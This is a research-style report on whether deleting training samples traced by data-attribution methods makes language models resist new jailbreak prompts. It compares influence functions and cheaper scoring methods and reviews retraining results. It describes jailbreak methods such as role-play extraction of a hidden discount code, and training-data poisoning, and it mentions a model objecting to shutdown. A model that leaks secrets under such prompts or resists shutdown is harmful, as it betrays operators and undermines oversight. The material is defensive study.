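# Does removing the training samples behind a harmful output protect a language model against unseen jailbreak prompts?

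## What is removed, and what counts as an unseen jailbreak?

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training sample contributed to a model's later behaviour. Researchers have used them to find mislabelled data, to study memorisation and, more recently, to study the safety of large language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts still elicit harmful answers. If attribution can trace those answers to particular training samples, a developer could delete the samples and retrain the model to make it harder to misuse.

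A weakness of the proposal is that the developer uses past attacks to choose which training samples to delete, but the goal is to resist future attacks. Whether the retrained model resists them depends a good deal on how much they differ from past ones.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. They then shape its behaviour with much smaller datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, each training sample pairs an instruction with a response, and training makes that response more probable. In preference training, each sample contains two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the other.

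Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with models that had one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens. They applied supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses, and then direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. The safety data entered during supervised fine-tuning, through three parts of Tülu 3 named WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot.

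A safety-trained model will usually refuse a plainly harmful request. A jailbreak prompt keeps the request but changes the wording around it to get the model to answer anyway. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack as taking a prompt P that asks for something safety training taught the model to avoid, and submitting a modified prompt P′ in the hope of an on-topic answer to P.

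In an invented example, an online shop runs a chat assistant whose instructions contain a staff discount code and an order never to reveal it. The shop has fine-tuned the assistant to keep such secrets, and the assistant refuses when a customer simply asks for the code. A second customer gets the code by asking the same question inside a role-play. That message is a jailbreak prompt. A tester who had tried only the plain question would have judged the assistant safe. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) raises this problem in its ethics section, noting that a model that refuses every harmful prompt may still comply with rephrased versions.

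Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why rewording works. One is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse one. Mismatched generalisation is hard to fix by deleting training samples, because it arises from samples that are missing from the training data.

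### The removal loop

The shop's developer would start by collecting jailbreak prompts that succeed, called guide prompts, and would use the harmful answers to choose which training samples to remove. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a different defence, but its filter gives a precise definition of success. A case is kept only if the model refuses the plain request and answers the jailbroken version. The filter left between 830 and 1,330 cases, depending on how readily the starting model refused.

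Next the developer gives every training sample an influence score, an estimate of how much extra weight on that sample would raise or lower the probability of the leaked answers. Most methods compare the changes that different texts would make to the model's parameters. A sample with a high positive score seems to make leaks more likely.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that long harmful answers are hard to trace because they consist largely of ordinary words, which drown out the signal from the few harmful passages. For long answers, they therefore stopped using the model's own outputs to guide the search. They had a classifier flag fewer than 200 suspicious samples in a training set of more than 40,000, checked those by hand, and scored the rest of the data against the confirmed ones. That may be a sensible engineering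 choice, but it means the loop now starts from known bad samples instead of successful attacks.

The developer then deletes the K samples with the highest scores. K varies widely between studies. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) intervened on 2.5% of its fine-tuning data, while *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) removed 20% of Tülu 3, or roughly 188,000 of 939,343 samples.

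After deleting the samples, researchers retrain from the same starting model with the same settings. Luo and colleagues also kept the training data in a fixed order, so that reshuffling could not explain a difference between two runs. All three groups deleted samples only from the fine-tuning data. If the shop's assistant plays along with role-play because of the novels and scripts in its pretraining text, deleting fine-tuning samples will not remove the cause.

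Finally, the developer tests the model by measuring the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer according to a judge (usually another model). The test should use held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing the deletions. It also needs a control called matched random removal, in which the developer deletes the same number of similar samples, chosen at random instead of by their scores.

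The samples that Reddy and colleagues removed include many that don't look harmful, such as failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems, though they stress that these patterns are only suggestive. Their filter also removed 41.0% of the WildGuardMix samples and 39.4% of the WildJailbreak samples, about twice the overall rate. Both datasets supply part of Tülu 3's safety data, and one of the removed examples that the paper prints is a plain refusal. A high score is therefore a poor guide to whether a person would call a sample bad, and removing high-scoring samples can also discard examples that teach the model to refuse.

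Reddy and colleagues guided their removal with 43,469 unsafe responses from an existing safety dataset, and collected no jailbreaks against the model for that purpose. No published study appears to run the whole loop, with successful jailbreaks as the guide, and then test the retrained model on a different attack generator. (An attack generator is any procedure, model or collection of templates that produces jailbreak prompts.)

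### Two meanings of "jailbreaking"

Some researchers use "jailbreaking" to mean slipping harmful samples into a model's training data, while others use it to mean typing adversarial prompts into a finished model. This report is about the second, but a search for work on data removal and jailbreaks turns up many papers about the first.

Pan and colleagues planted 97 unsafe prompt-response pairs among more than 41,000 harmless conversations, and 65 in a second experiment, to test whether attribution could find them. They then tested the retrained models on held-out prompts from the same sources as the planted pairs, 30 in the first experiment and 20 in the second. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Data to Defense*, assume a similar adversary, who adds harmful questions and answers to a fine-tuning set, but their defence rewrites ordinary samples and deletes none. Their review of earlier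 work mentions both meanings of "jailbreak", attacks through fine-tuning and prompts at use time, but in their limitations section they restrict their own claim to the first and leave the second to other research. The same group uses the clearer phrase "training-based jailbreaking" in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (2024). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) still lists fine-tuning attacks and prompt attacks under a single heading.

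A defence against planted samples may not protect against adversarial prompts. Suppose a disgruntled employee adds fifty conversations to the shop's training data in which the assistant gives out codes to anyone who asks. If the developer finds and deletes all fifty, the assistant behaves as it would have without the sabotage, so it still falls for the role-play. Wei and colleagues got past the safety training of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models of early 2023, on more than 96% of their test prompts. They used a chat interface and had no access to the training data.

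Conversely, a model that behaves well towards users can have very little protection against changes in its training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), one model fine-tuned for safety scored 0.09 on a measure of harmful answering, where lower is safer. After further fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations, it scored 0.83.

From here on, "jailbreak" means an adversarial prompt at use time.

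### Four degrees of "unseen"

Chang and colleagues drew part of their test set from a benchmark of 1,212 jailbreak prompts, each of which wraps one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 attack templates. Since 27,300 combinations are possible, a prompt can be new even if its request and template are both familiar. A prompt can also contain a new request or a new kind of template. "Unseen" covers all three cases, and we would learn different things from testing each.

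| Degree | What is new | What the shop would test |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Only the wording; the generator and the request are known | Fresh role-play messages from the same generator, again asking for the discount code |
| New request | The request too; the generator is known | The same role-play generator, now asking for the date of an unannounced sale |
| New family | The kind of attack generator | Machine-optimised strings of characters, or a long friendly conversation, in place of role-play |
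| Adaptive attack | An attack developed against the retrained assistant with knowledge of the defence | An attacker who knows how the shop chose its deletions and keeps revising the attack until the code appears |

Papers seldom use these labels, and the phrase "out-of-distribution" may not make clear which degree a test reached. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on 100 harmful requests and tests on 100 different ones in the same attack format, so it tests on new requests. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran six attack strategies with different requests for training and testing, so even their "in-distribution" test involves new requests. Their "out-of-distribution" test applies an altered version of each known strategy, which falls somewhere between a new request and a new family. Their strongest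 defence, a filter on incoming prompts, cut attack success more than 240-fold on the in-distribution test, but more than 15-fold on the altered strategies.

Tests on new families leave a whole kind of attack out of the defence's training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) holds out the template-style attack whose structure differs most from the rest. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) leaves out each of four attack families in turn. This study is the closest to the shop's problem because its attacks try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the families it had not trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which adjusts selected components inside the model, reports a version trained on plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks. That version rejected 96.44% of attacks on average,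 against 96.58% for one trained on three kinds of attack data. Some defences can evidently protect against unfamiliar families on some tests, but none of these three works by deleting training data, so they serve here as examples of how to build the test.

Reddy and colleagues deleted training data and tested the retrained models on new families of jailbreak. They used two attack generators, one that optimises strings of characters and one that spreads a request over a conversation. Neither was used to choose which data to delete.

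Adaptive attacks need a separate test because the attacker reacts to the defence. Peng and colleagues note that attackers have publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. Wei and colleagues use "adaptive" in a weaker sense, for an attacker who picks the next variation after seeing how the model answered the last. In the stronger sense used in the table, the attacker also knows about the defence. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) separately evaluates a known attack, related attacks, attacks that need no access to the model's internals, and adaptive attacks.

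### The claim as a chain

It helps to write the claim down exactly. Let D be the training data, G the guide prompts, H the held-out prompts, and S(G) the K samples that score highest on G. Let R be a matched random removal of K samples, and let A(X, H) be the attack success rate on H after training on X. The claim predicts that

A(D without S(G), H) < A(D without R, H).

R is the comparison because deleting any K samples and retraining will change a model somewhat. Transfer means that the removal itself reduces harmful outputs on the held-out prompts. It requires four links to hold, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

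1. The scores find real causes. They could fail to do so if, for example, the shop's highest scores went to ordinary chats about prices, which share a vocabulary with the leaked answers and did nothing to produce them.

2. Deleting those causes changes the behaviour. A sample may really have taught the assistant to play along with a role-play, and its deletion may still achieve nothing because hundreds of similar samples remain. Luo and colleagues report a split of this kind for a related behaviour, declining to answer unanswerable questions: rewriting the responses in high-scoring samples shifted it strongly, while deleting the same samples had weak and inconsistent effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a modest effect from deletion, with a model's rate of misaligned answers falling from about 45% to 40%.

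3. Other jailbreaks share those causes. The shop's deletions might end the role-play leaks completely and leave the optimised strings of characters as effective as before, because those strings exploit something else in the training.

4. The measured fall is not an artefact. Retraining alone shifts which attacks work. When Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the samples used after pretraining, the most effective of their 91 templates stayed the most effective in 67% of model pairs, so in a third of pairs it changed with no deletion at all. The judge matters too: according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the choice of evaluator affects how much robustness a defence appears to add. A shop whose judge looked only for the exact code would record a success if the assistant began to spell it out backwards.

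## How is a harmful output traced to training samples?

The direct way to find out what one training sample contributed to a harmful answer is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for every sample in a dataset of several hundred thousand would take as many training runs. Attribution methods replace those runs with a calculation on a model that already exists. Of these methods, the influence function, an old tool from statistics, has the clearest theory. Most methods that need less compute leave out parts of the same calculation, so it helps to derive it first.

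### The influence function

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make a loss small. The loss L(z, θ) is high when the model gives the response in sample z a low probability. Training tries to minimise the average loss over all N samples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one sample z a little extra weight, ε. The best parameters move to a new point θ(ε), which minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The slope at a minimum is zero, so

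∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇, the gradient, lists the slope with respect to each parameter. To follow the minimum as the weight grows, differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. (This H is a matrix and has nothing to do with the set of held-out prompts.)

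The result says how the parameters shift, but the developer wants to know how the model's behaviour shifts. Let f(θ) be any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

This is the influence score. For jailbreaks, f would be the mean log-probability of the harmful answers to the guide prompts. Luo and colleagues used an f of this form for unanswerable questions. They averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each target response, then averaged the results over 300 target queries. The shop's developer would average the log-probabilities of the leaked codes in the same way.

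With this f, the samples to delete are the ones with the highest positive scores. Some papers instead define f as the loss on the target answers. Loss falls as probability rises, so the samples to delete are then the ones with the most negative scores. Luo and colleagues call their highest-scoring samples "supposedly helpful", which only means helpful to whatever f measures. If f measured leaked discount codes, the "helpful" samples would be the ones to remove.

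### What curvature does to the ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters, with H = diag(4, 1) and ∇f = (1, 1). Sample A has the loss gradient (−2, 0) and sample B has (0, −1). Training moves parameters against the loss gradient, so A pushes the first parameter up with strength 2 and B pushes the second up with strength 1. Both raise f.

The influence score of A is −(1, 1) · (−2/4, 0) = 0.5, and the score of B is −(1, 1) · (0, −1/1) = 1, so B ranks first. Without H, each score is the negative dot product of the gradients, which gives 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first.

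The ranking reverses because the average training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so the same push moves the first parameter less. A pushes twice as hard as B but moves the model half as far. A developer who could delete only one sample would delete B if they used the full formula, but A if they left out H.

Nobody can compute H directly for a large model because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with one billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to handle models with up to 52 billion parameters.

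EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which splits H into one block per layer. Within a layer, each weight's gradient is the product of the signal entering the layer and the error signal coming back from its output. EK-FAC treats these two signals as statistically independent, so it can approximate the block with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have nearly 17 million rows, one per weight, while the two smaller matrices have about 4,096 rows each.

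The small matrices also give a set of directions along which the block is roughly diagonal. Their estimates of the curvature along those directions can be inaccurate, so EK-FAC measures it again using gradients projected onto each direction. It then divides the push in each direction by the curvature in that direction, as in the two-parameter example.

A developer has to multiply ∇f by H⁻¹ only once for each f. They then compute one gradient per training sample and take its product with the result.

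Two studies that use EK-FAC may still produce different rankings if they apply it to different layers. Grosse et al. and Luo et al. both apply it only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately. In a test on a very small model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.612 when EK-FAC is applied to all the layers considered and 0.523 when it is applied to the MLP layers alone.

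Researchers also add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature before dividing. Without it, directions with almost no curvature would produce very large scores. In the example, damping changes the scores to 2/(4 + λ) for A and 1/(1 + λ) for B. The scores tie at λ = 2, and A ranks first again at higher values. The choice of λ can therefore change which samples the developer deletes.

### From a small change in weight to a deletion

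The influence score I_f(z) is the slope of f with respect to ε at ε = 0. Each sample starts with a weight of 1/N, so deleting it means setting ε to −1/N, and the predicted change in f is −I_f(z)/N. To predict the effect of deleting K samples, the developer adds up the predicted changes for each one.

This formula extends a straight line from a single point, so it becomes less reliable the further it extrapolates. The error appears even when the "model" is just the average of a list of numbers, with squared error as its loss, so that H is known exactly. Deleting K of the N numbers moves the average N/(N − K) times as far as the formula predicts. That ratio is 1.03 for deleting 2.5% of the data, the share that Luo and colleagues intervened on, and 1.25 for deleting 20%, the share that Reddy and colleagues removed. A language model's loss has a much less regular shape, so it has no such simple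 correction.

The derivation also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, but language models seldom reach one. Developers stop training earlier to save money and avoid overfitting, and a large network may have many equally good minima. H may then have no inverse, or negative curvature in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add damping.

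The drawback is that the score now estimates only how the model would change if z had more weight but the model's outputs and parameters had to stay close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this constrained change. They did not test how well it matches the effect of real retraining, and they note that earlier work had found influence functions to be a poor guide to that effect. Only retraining experiments can show whether deleting samples changes the model as the scores predict.

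### Two cheaper methods

Many safety studies leave out H. One popular choice is LESS, which was originally designed to select instruction-tuning data. It computes the cosine of the angle between the gradient of a training sample and the gradient of the target answers. Pan and colleagues use the same approach.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the gradients' lengths. In the two-parameter example, A and B both score 0.71 because their gradients make the same angle with the target. By contrast, the full formula ranks B first, and the plain gradient product ranks A first.

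Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared LESS with a method that uses no gradients. They studied OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. After preference training on 378,341 pairs of responses, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests it had refused before this training, when the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction.

To adapt LESS to preference pairs, Xiao and Aranguri first trained a small set of add-on parameters on a random 5% of the data. They computed the gradient of the preference loss for every pair with respect to only those parameters, and rescaled it as the Adam optimiser does during training. They then used a random projection to compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. They repeated this at several checkpoints and averaged the scores.

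Their own method compares activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads text. They ran each pair's accepted and rejected responses through the model as it was before preference training. They averaged the layer 20 activations over each response and subtracted the rejected average from the accepted one. The resulting vector is meant to capture the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They built a similar vector for the unwanted behaviour by subtracting the activations for harmless answers from those for harmful ones on 150 prompts and averaging the results. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

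| Method | Computed for each pair | H100 hours | Cost of ranking all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Average activations for two responses | 12 | $30 |
| LESS | Gradient of the preference loss | 128 | $320 |
| Language-model judge | Toxicity ratings for two responses | Not applicable | $500 |

The dollar figures assume a price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a data-centre chip. Activation scoring is more than ten times cheaper than LESS, but these costs cover only the ranking. A developer's full cost would also include finding the 150 prompts. To do this, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from two versions of the model, for a total of 3.2 million answers. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so the comparison between the methods is fair.

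Activation scoring has a weaker theoretical basis than influence functions because it doesn't estimate what would happen if a sample's weight changed. If the model already prefers the accepted response in a pair by a wide margin, the pair's gradient is close to zero, and giving the pair more weight would barely change the model. But the difference in activations can still be large enough to rank the pair near the top.

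Xiao and Aranguri checked that their target vector captured the behaviour. When they added it at double strength to the earlier model's activations, harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction but barely changed on plain harmful requests. This supports the target vector, but it can't show that any particular pair caused the problem. To test that, they had to retrain the model without the top-ranked pairs. This reduced harmful answers under both methods, and which method worked better depended on how many pairs they deleted.

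### How the guide prompts shape the scores

The guide prompts affect the influence scores only through ∇f. If the shop's developer chose different guide prompts that changed ∇f from (1, 1) to (1, 0), sample A would still score 0.5, but sample B would fall from 1 to 0. The ranking would reverse even though the model, the training data and H stayed the same.

Since f is an average over guide prompts, each sample's score is an average too. If ninety of the shop's hundred guide prompts come from a role-play generator, the scores will mostly reflect how samples affect role-play prompts. A sample that matters only for the other ten prompts may rank too low to be deleted. Xiao and Aranguri also tried scoring each pair by its best match with any of the 150 prompts. This gives more weight to pairs that strongly resemble one kind of prompt, but only if the guide set includes that kind.

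Another limitation is that f measures only the probability of the exact replies in which the assistant revealed the code, while the developer wants it to stop revealing the code in any wording. Deleting training samples could make those replies less likely but leave the assistant just as likely to reveal the code in other words.

Luo and colleagues found that the choice of target queries can affect where the trained model's behavior changes. Their 300 target queries came mainly from two categories, questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise. They rewrote the responses in high-scoring training samples to teach the model to decline. The model's tendency to decline increased most in those two categories, and much less for subjective or underspecified questions. Rewriting randomly chosen samples had a relatively broader effect. Luo and colleagues wanted a targeted change,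 but such a narrow effect may be a problem for a developer trying to stop unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Harmless words in harmful answers

The gradient of a whole answer is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so the ordinary words in a long answer can outweigh the harmful ones, even when the guide prompts are well chosen.

Imagine that the shop's assistant leaks the code in a friendly reply of 200 tokens, five of which spell out the code. Suppose each code token contributes a gradient of 4 in a "leak" direction, while each of the other 195 contributes 0.5 in a "friendly shop talk" direction. The totals are 20 for leaking and 97.5 for shop talk. A training sample that teaches only shop talk then has a cosine of 0.98 with the whole answer, and one that teaches only leaking has a cosine of 0.20. The code tokens pull eight times as hard individually and still lose. (Real ordinary tokens won't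 all pull in one direction, so the example exaggerates the effect.)

To measure this problem, Pan and colleagues used single tokens as attribution targets and checked how well each one identified the unsafe samples they had planted. Common words such as "and" and "the" were almost useless, while words such as "poison" and "weapon" did much better. Combining the best tokens improved detection at first, but adding more eventually made it worse. They could identify the best tokens only because they already knew which samples were unsafe, so the experiment diagnoses the problem but isn't a method a developer could copy.

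Detection became much more accurate when Pan and colleagues switched from the model's own answers to confirmed unsafe samples. They report accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect and a random ranking would score about 0.2% on their data. In one experiment with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, accuracy was 4.7% with the model's own answers and 52.0% with the confirmed samples. Of the 100 highest-ranked samples, 14 were unsafe in the first case and 51 in the second.

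Dilution probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the confirmed samples are also full responses with many ordinary words. They also come from the same planted source as the samples Pan and colleagues were trying to find, so they resemble those samples more than the model's own answers do. A developer facing jailbreaks may have no such source of confirmed samples.

### Scoring against a concept

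Attribution methods can also select training samples only because they share wording with the target output. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training sequences behind a reply in which an assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the reply but were related in theme. One, for example, was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. Larger models seem to reduce this problem, but most models in the removal studies are much closer in size to the smaller model.

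Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid the problem by changing f. They begin with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A simple classifier trained on activations can supply such a direction. They then define f as the strength of that trait when the model processes a test example x:

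f(θ) = v · a(x, θ),

where a(x, θ) stands for the activations at one layer. H and the training gradients stay as they were.

In one example, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence traced it to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This example was hand-picked, but the methods' scores also had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets that Kowal and colleagues tested.

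Changing f doesn't save time. Scoring 1,000 training samples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, excluding the time spent inverting H. To speed up scoring, Kowal and colleagues treat all directions as equally curved, drop the terms that connect parameters to activations, and replace the remaining gradient with a difference in activations. The score then depends on how much more strongly the training response expresses the trait than the model's own response to the same prompt. This method, called projection difference, took 142 seconds. A simpler method, vector filter, uses only the training response and took 57 seconds.

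Projection difference is closely related to Xiao and Aranguri's score, which uses the rejected response where Kowal and colleagues use the model's own. The derivation therefore gives activation scoring some theoretical support, but it relies on several approximations. In the two-parameter example, dropping H alone reversed the ranking.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on datasets in which half the samples were sound and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or arithmetic mistakes. Training on such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They ranked the samples, deleted some, retrained the model, and had a judge rate it for the chosen trait. For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, projection difference did better on the opinion and medical data.

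The versions that need less compute worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour under test, but much worse when it did not. With the arithmetic data, vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the samples that made the model "evil". It scores samples by resemblance, and wrong sums don't resemble evil behaviour. Methods that use gradients performed better on this data because they estimate how a sample affects the model.

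The ranking of the methods changed again on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which roughly 2–3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on just the 5% that vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when more than 10% of the data was kept, and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when very little was kept.

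None of these experiments used jailbreak prompts. To apply Concept Influence to the shop's problem, the developer would need a direction that represents giving away secrets, probably built by comparing leaks with refusals on the guide prompts. This direction should depend less on the wording of particular replies, but it would still come from known attacks. If another family of jailbreaks causes leaks without moving the activations in that direction, the samples responsible could receive low scores and stay in the training data.

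## Does deleting the top-ranked samples change the behaviour it targets?

If the shop's developer deletes the top-ranked samples and retrains, but the assistant still leaks the code on the prompts used to find those samples, there is no improvement to carry over to new jailbreaks. Several retraining experiments have ended similarly. Deletion has worked well when one distinct batch of bad data caused the behaviour and the researchers found most of it. With ordinary fine-tuning data, the effects have often been small or erratic.

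### Deletion compared with rewriting

The most direct evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who compared several ways of changing the same samples. They fine-tuned four open models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on 64,000 samples from Tülu 3. They targeted abstention, which means declining to answer unanswerable questions. They paired each of 300 target queries with an abstention, scored every sample against these pairs, and took 1,600 samples (2.5%) from each end of the ranking. According to the scores, the top 1,600 teach a model to abstain and the bottom 1,600 teach it to answer anyway.

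They then retrained each model several times, changing only how they treated the selected samples. In some runs they deleted these samples, and in others they doubled the samples' weight. In the rest they kept each instruction but replaced its response with a stock abstention or a stock phrase agreeing to help. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen samples.

Deleting the bottom 1,600 samples should have made the models abstain more, and deleting the top 1,600 should have made them abstain less, but neither happened reliably. The effects were unstable during training and sometimes ran in the wrong direction. Doubling the weights worked no better. Luo and colleagues also tried changing 800 and 3,200 samples, but deleting more did not produce a consistently larger effect.

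Replacing the responses in the bottom 1,600 samples with abstentions did work, raising the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by 7 to 16 percentage points. Rewriting random samples in the same way raised it by less than 6 points in every model. Rewriting more samples generally strengthened the effect. The models also abstained on more answerable questions. For OLMo2-7B, the proportion of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68–71%.

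### The safety results

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests, using only OLMo2-7B. They set f to the log-probability of refusals to 300 harmful prompts, a third of them from WildJailbreak. A high score therefore predicts that a sample strengthens refusal, so a safety developer would delete the lowest-ranked samples.

The table shows their results on new prompts from WildJailbreak, on DAN (a collection of jailbreak prompts found online), on the harmful requests in HarmBench, and on XSTest, which checks for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Higher scores are better in every column.

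| Change to 1,600 samples | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.693 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete bottom-ranked | 0.784 | 0.677 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Delete top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.667 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete random | 0.763 | 0.643 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Rewrite bottom-ranked as refusals | 0.831 | 0.700 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite top-ranked as refusals | 0.880 | 0.750 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
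| Rewrite random as refusals | 0.795 | 0.673 | 0.844 | 0.504 |

Deleting the samples that supposedly weaken refusal left the model slightly worse on all three safety tests than deleting nothing. The model still scored two to three points better than after random deletion, so the result would satisfy the inequality in the first section. But deleting the samples that supposedly strengthen refusal beat random deletion by almost the same margin. If the scores reflected real causes, the two deletions should have had opposite effects on safety. The table has no error bars, so these gaps may be noise. Either way, comparing only with random deletion could have misled the developer, and deleting from the opposite end of the ranking is a useful second check.

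Rewriting the top-ranked samples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by nearly nine points but halved the XSTest score to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal. That may be only part of the explanation, because the XSTest score also fell to 0.252 when they rewrote those samples as compliant responses.

### Deleting up to half the data

Deleting 2.5% or 5% of a dataset may be too little. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested much larger deletions in *IF-Guide*. They trained Pythia-160M, a small model, on one billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the samples that made it produce toxic language. The model's own toxic outputs were too rare and too similar to one another to guide the search, so they used toxic passages from an existing benchmark. They then removed the top 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50% of samples and trained a new model from scratch each time.

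Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model also became worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity rose by 21%), and its accuracy at completing passages fell by 13%. Coalson and colleagues compared these models with the original, not with models trained after removing the same amount of data at random, so some of the decline in performance may come from training on half as much text.

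Filtering the data with an ordinary toxicity classifier worked better. When Coalson and colleagues did this, the expected maximum toxicity (the average, over test prompts, of the worst score among 25 completions) fell 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339, with no loss of fluency on ordinary text. But the comparison favoured the classifier, because they also used it to score the results and they replaced the filtered text with clean text, which kept the dataset the same size.

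### Suppressing tokens

Coalson and colleagues concluded that whole documents were the wrong unit to delete. A long document may contain a few toxic words among thousands of harmless ones, so deleting it also removes useful text. They also found that common words and punctuation inflated the scores.

They made three changes. To cancel out the common words, they subtracted the average gradient for non-toxic passages from the average for toxic ones. They then scored each token separately and selected the highest-scoring tokens, along with one neighbour on each side, up to a limit of 2% of the data. They took these from the documents with the most high-scoring tokens first, to avoid picking up isolated errors. Finally, they changed the training loss. If T is the set of selected tokens in a document and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, the new loss is

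−Σ log pⱼ (for tokens outside T) + λ Σ log pⱼ (for tokens in T).

The first sum is the usual loss, which rewards the model for predicting a token. The second has the opposite sign, so it penalises the model for predicting a token in T. With λ = 0, training ignores those tokens, which is close to deleting them, although the model still reads them as context. With λ = 1, the model learns to avoid them.

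The two settings therefore compare removing a lesson with teaching its opposite, on the same tokens. The results for Pythia-410M were:

| Training data or loss | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.57 | 58% | 20.8 |
| Filtered with a classifier | 0.36 | 33% | 20.6 |
| Selected tokens ignored (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 26% | 20.8 |
| Selected tokens penalised (λ = 1) | 0.14 | 9% | 21.9 |

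Ignoring 2% of the tokens nearly halved toxicity and barely reduced fluency, so deletion can work when it is precise enough, at least for toxic language. The penalty then halved toxicity again, but it has to be used with care because log pⱼ falls without limit as pⱼ approaches zero. When λ was above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

Across four models trained from scratch, the penalty reduced expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. The larger models lost more fluency. For Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to the limited training data. The drop in fluency was negligible when they applied the penalty in a later round of training instead.

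These experiments don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. The base models had no safety training, so an attack had no learned refusals to get around. A toxicity score also depends on offensive language, so it can miss a harmful answer that is polite. For example, a toxicity classifier wouldn't flag the shop's assistant for politely giving out the discount code.

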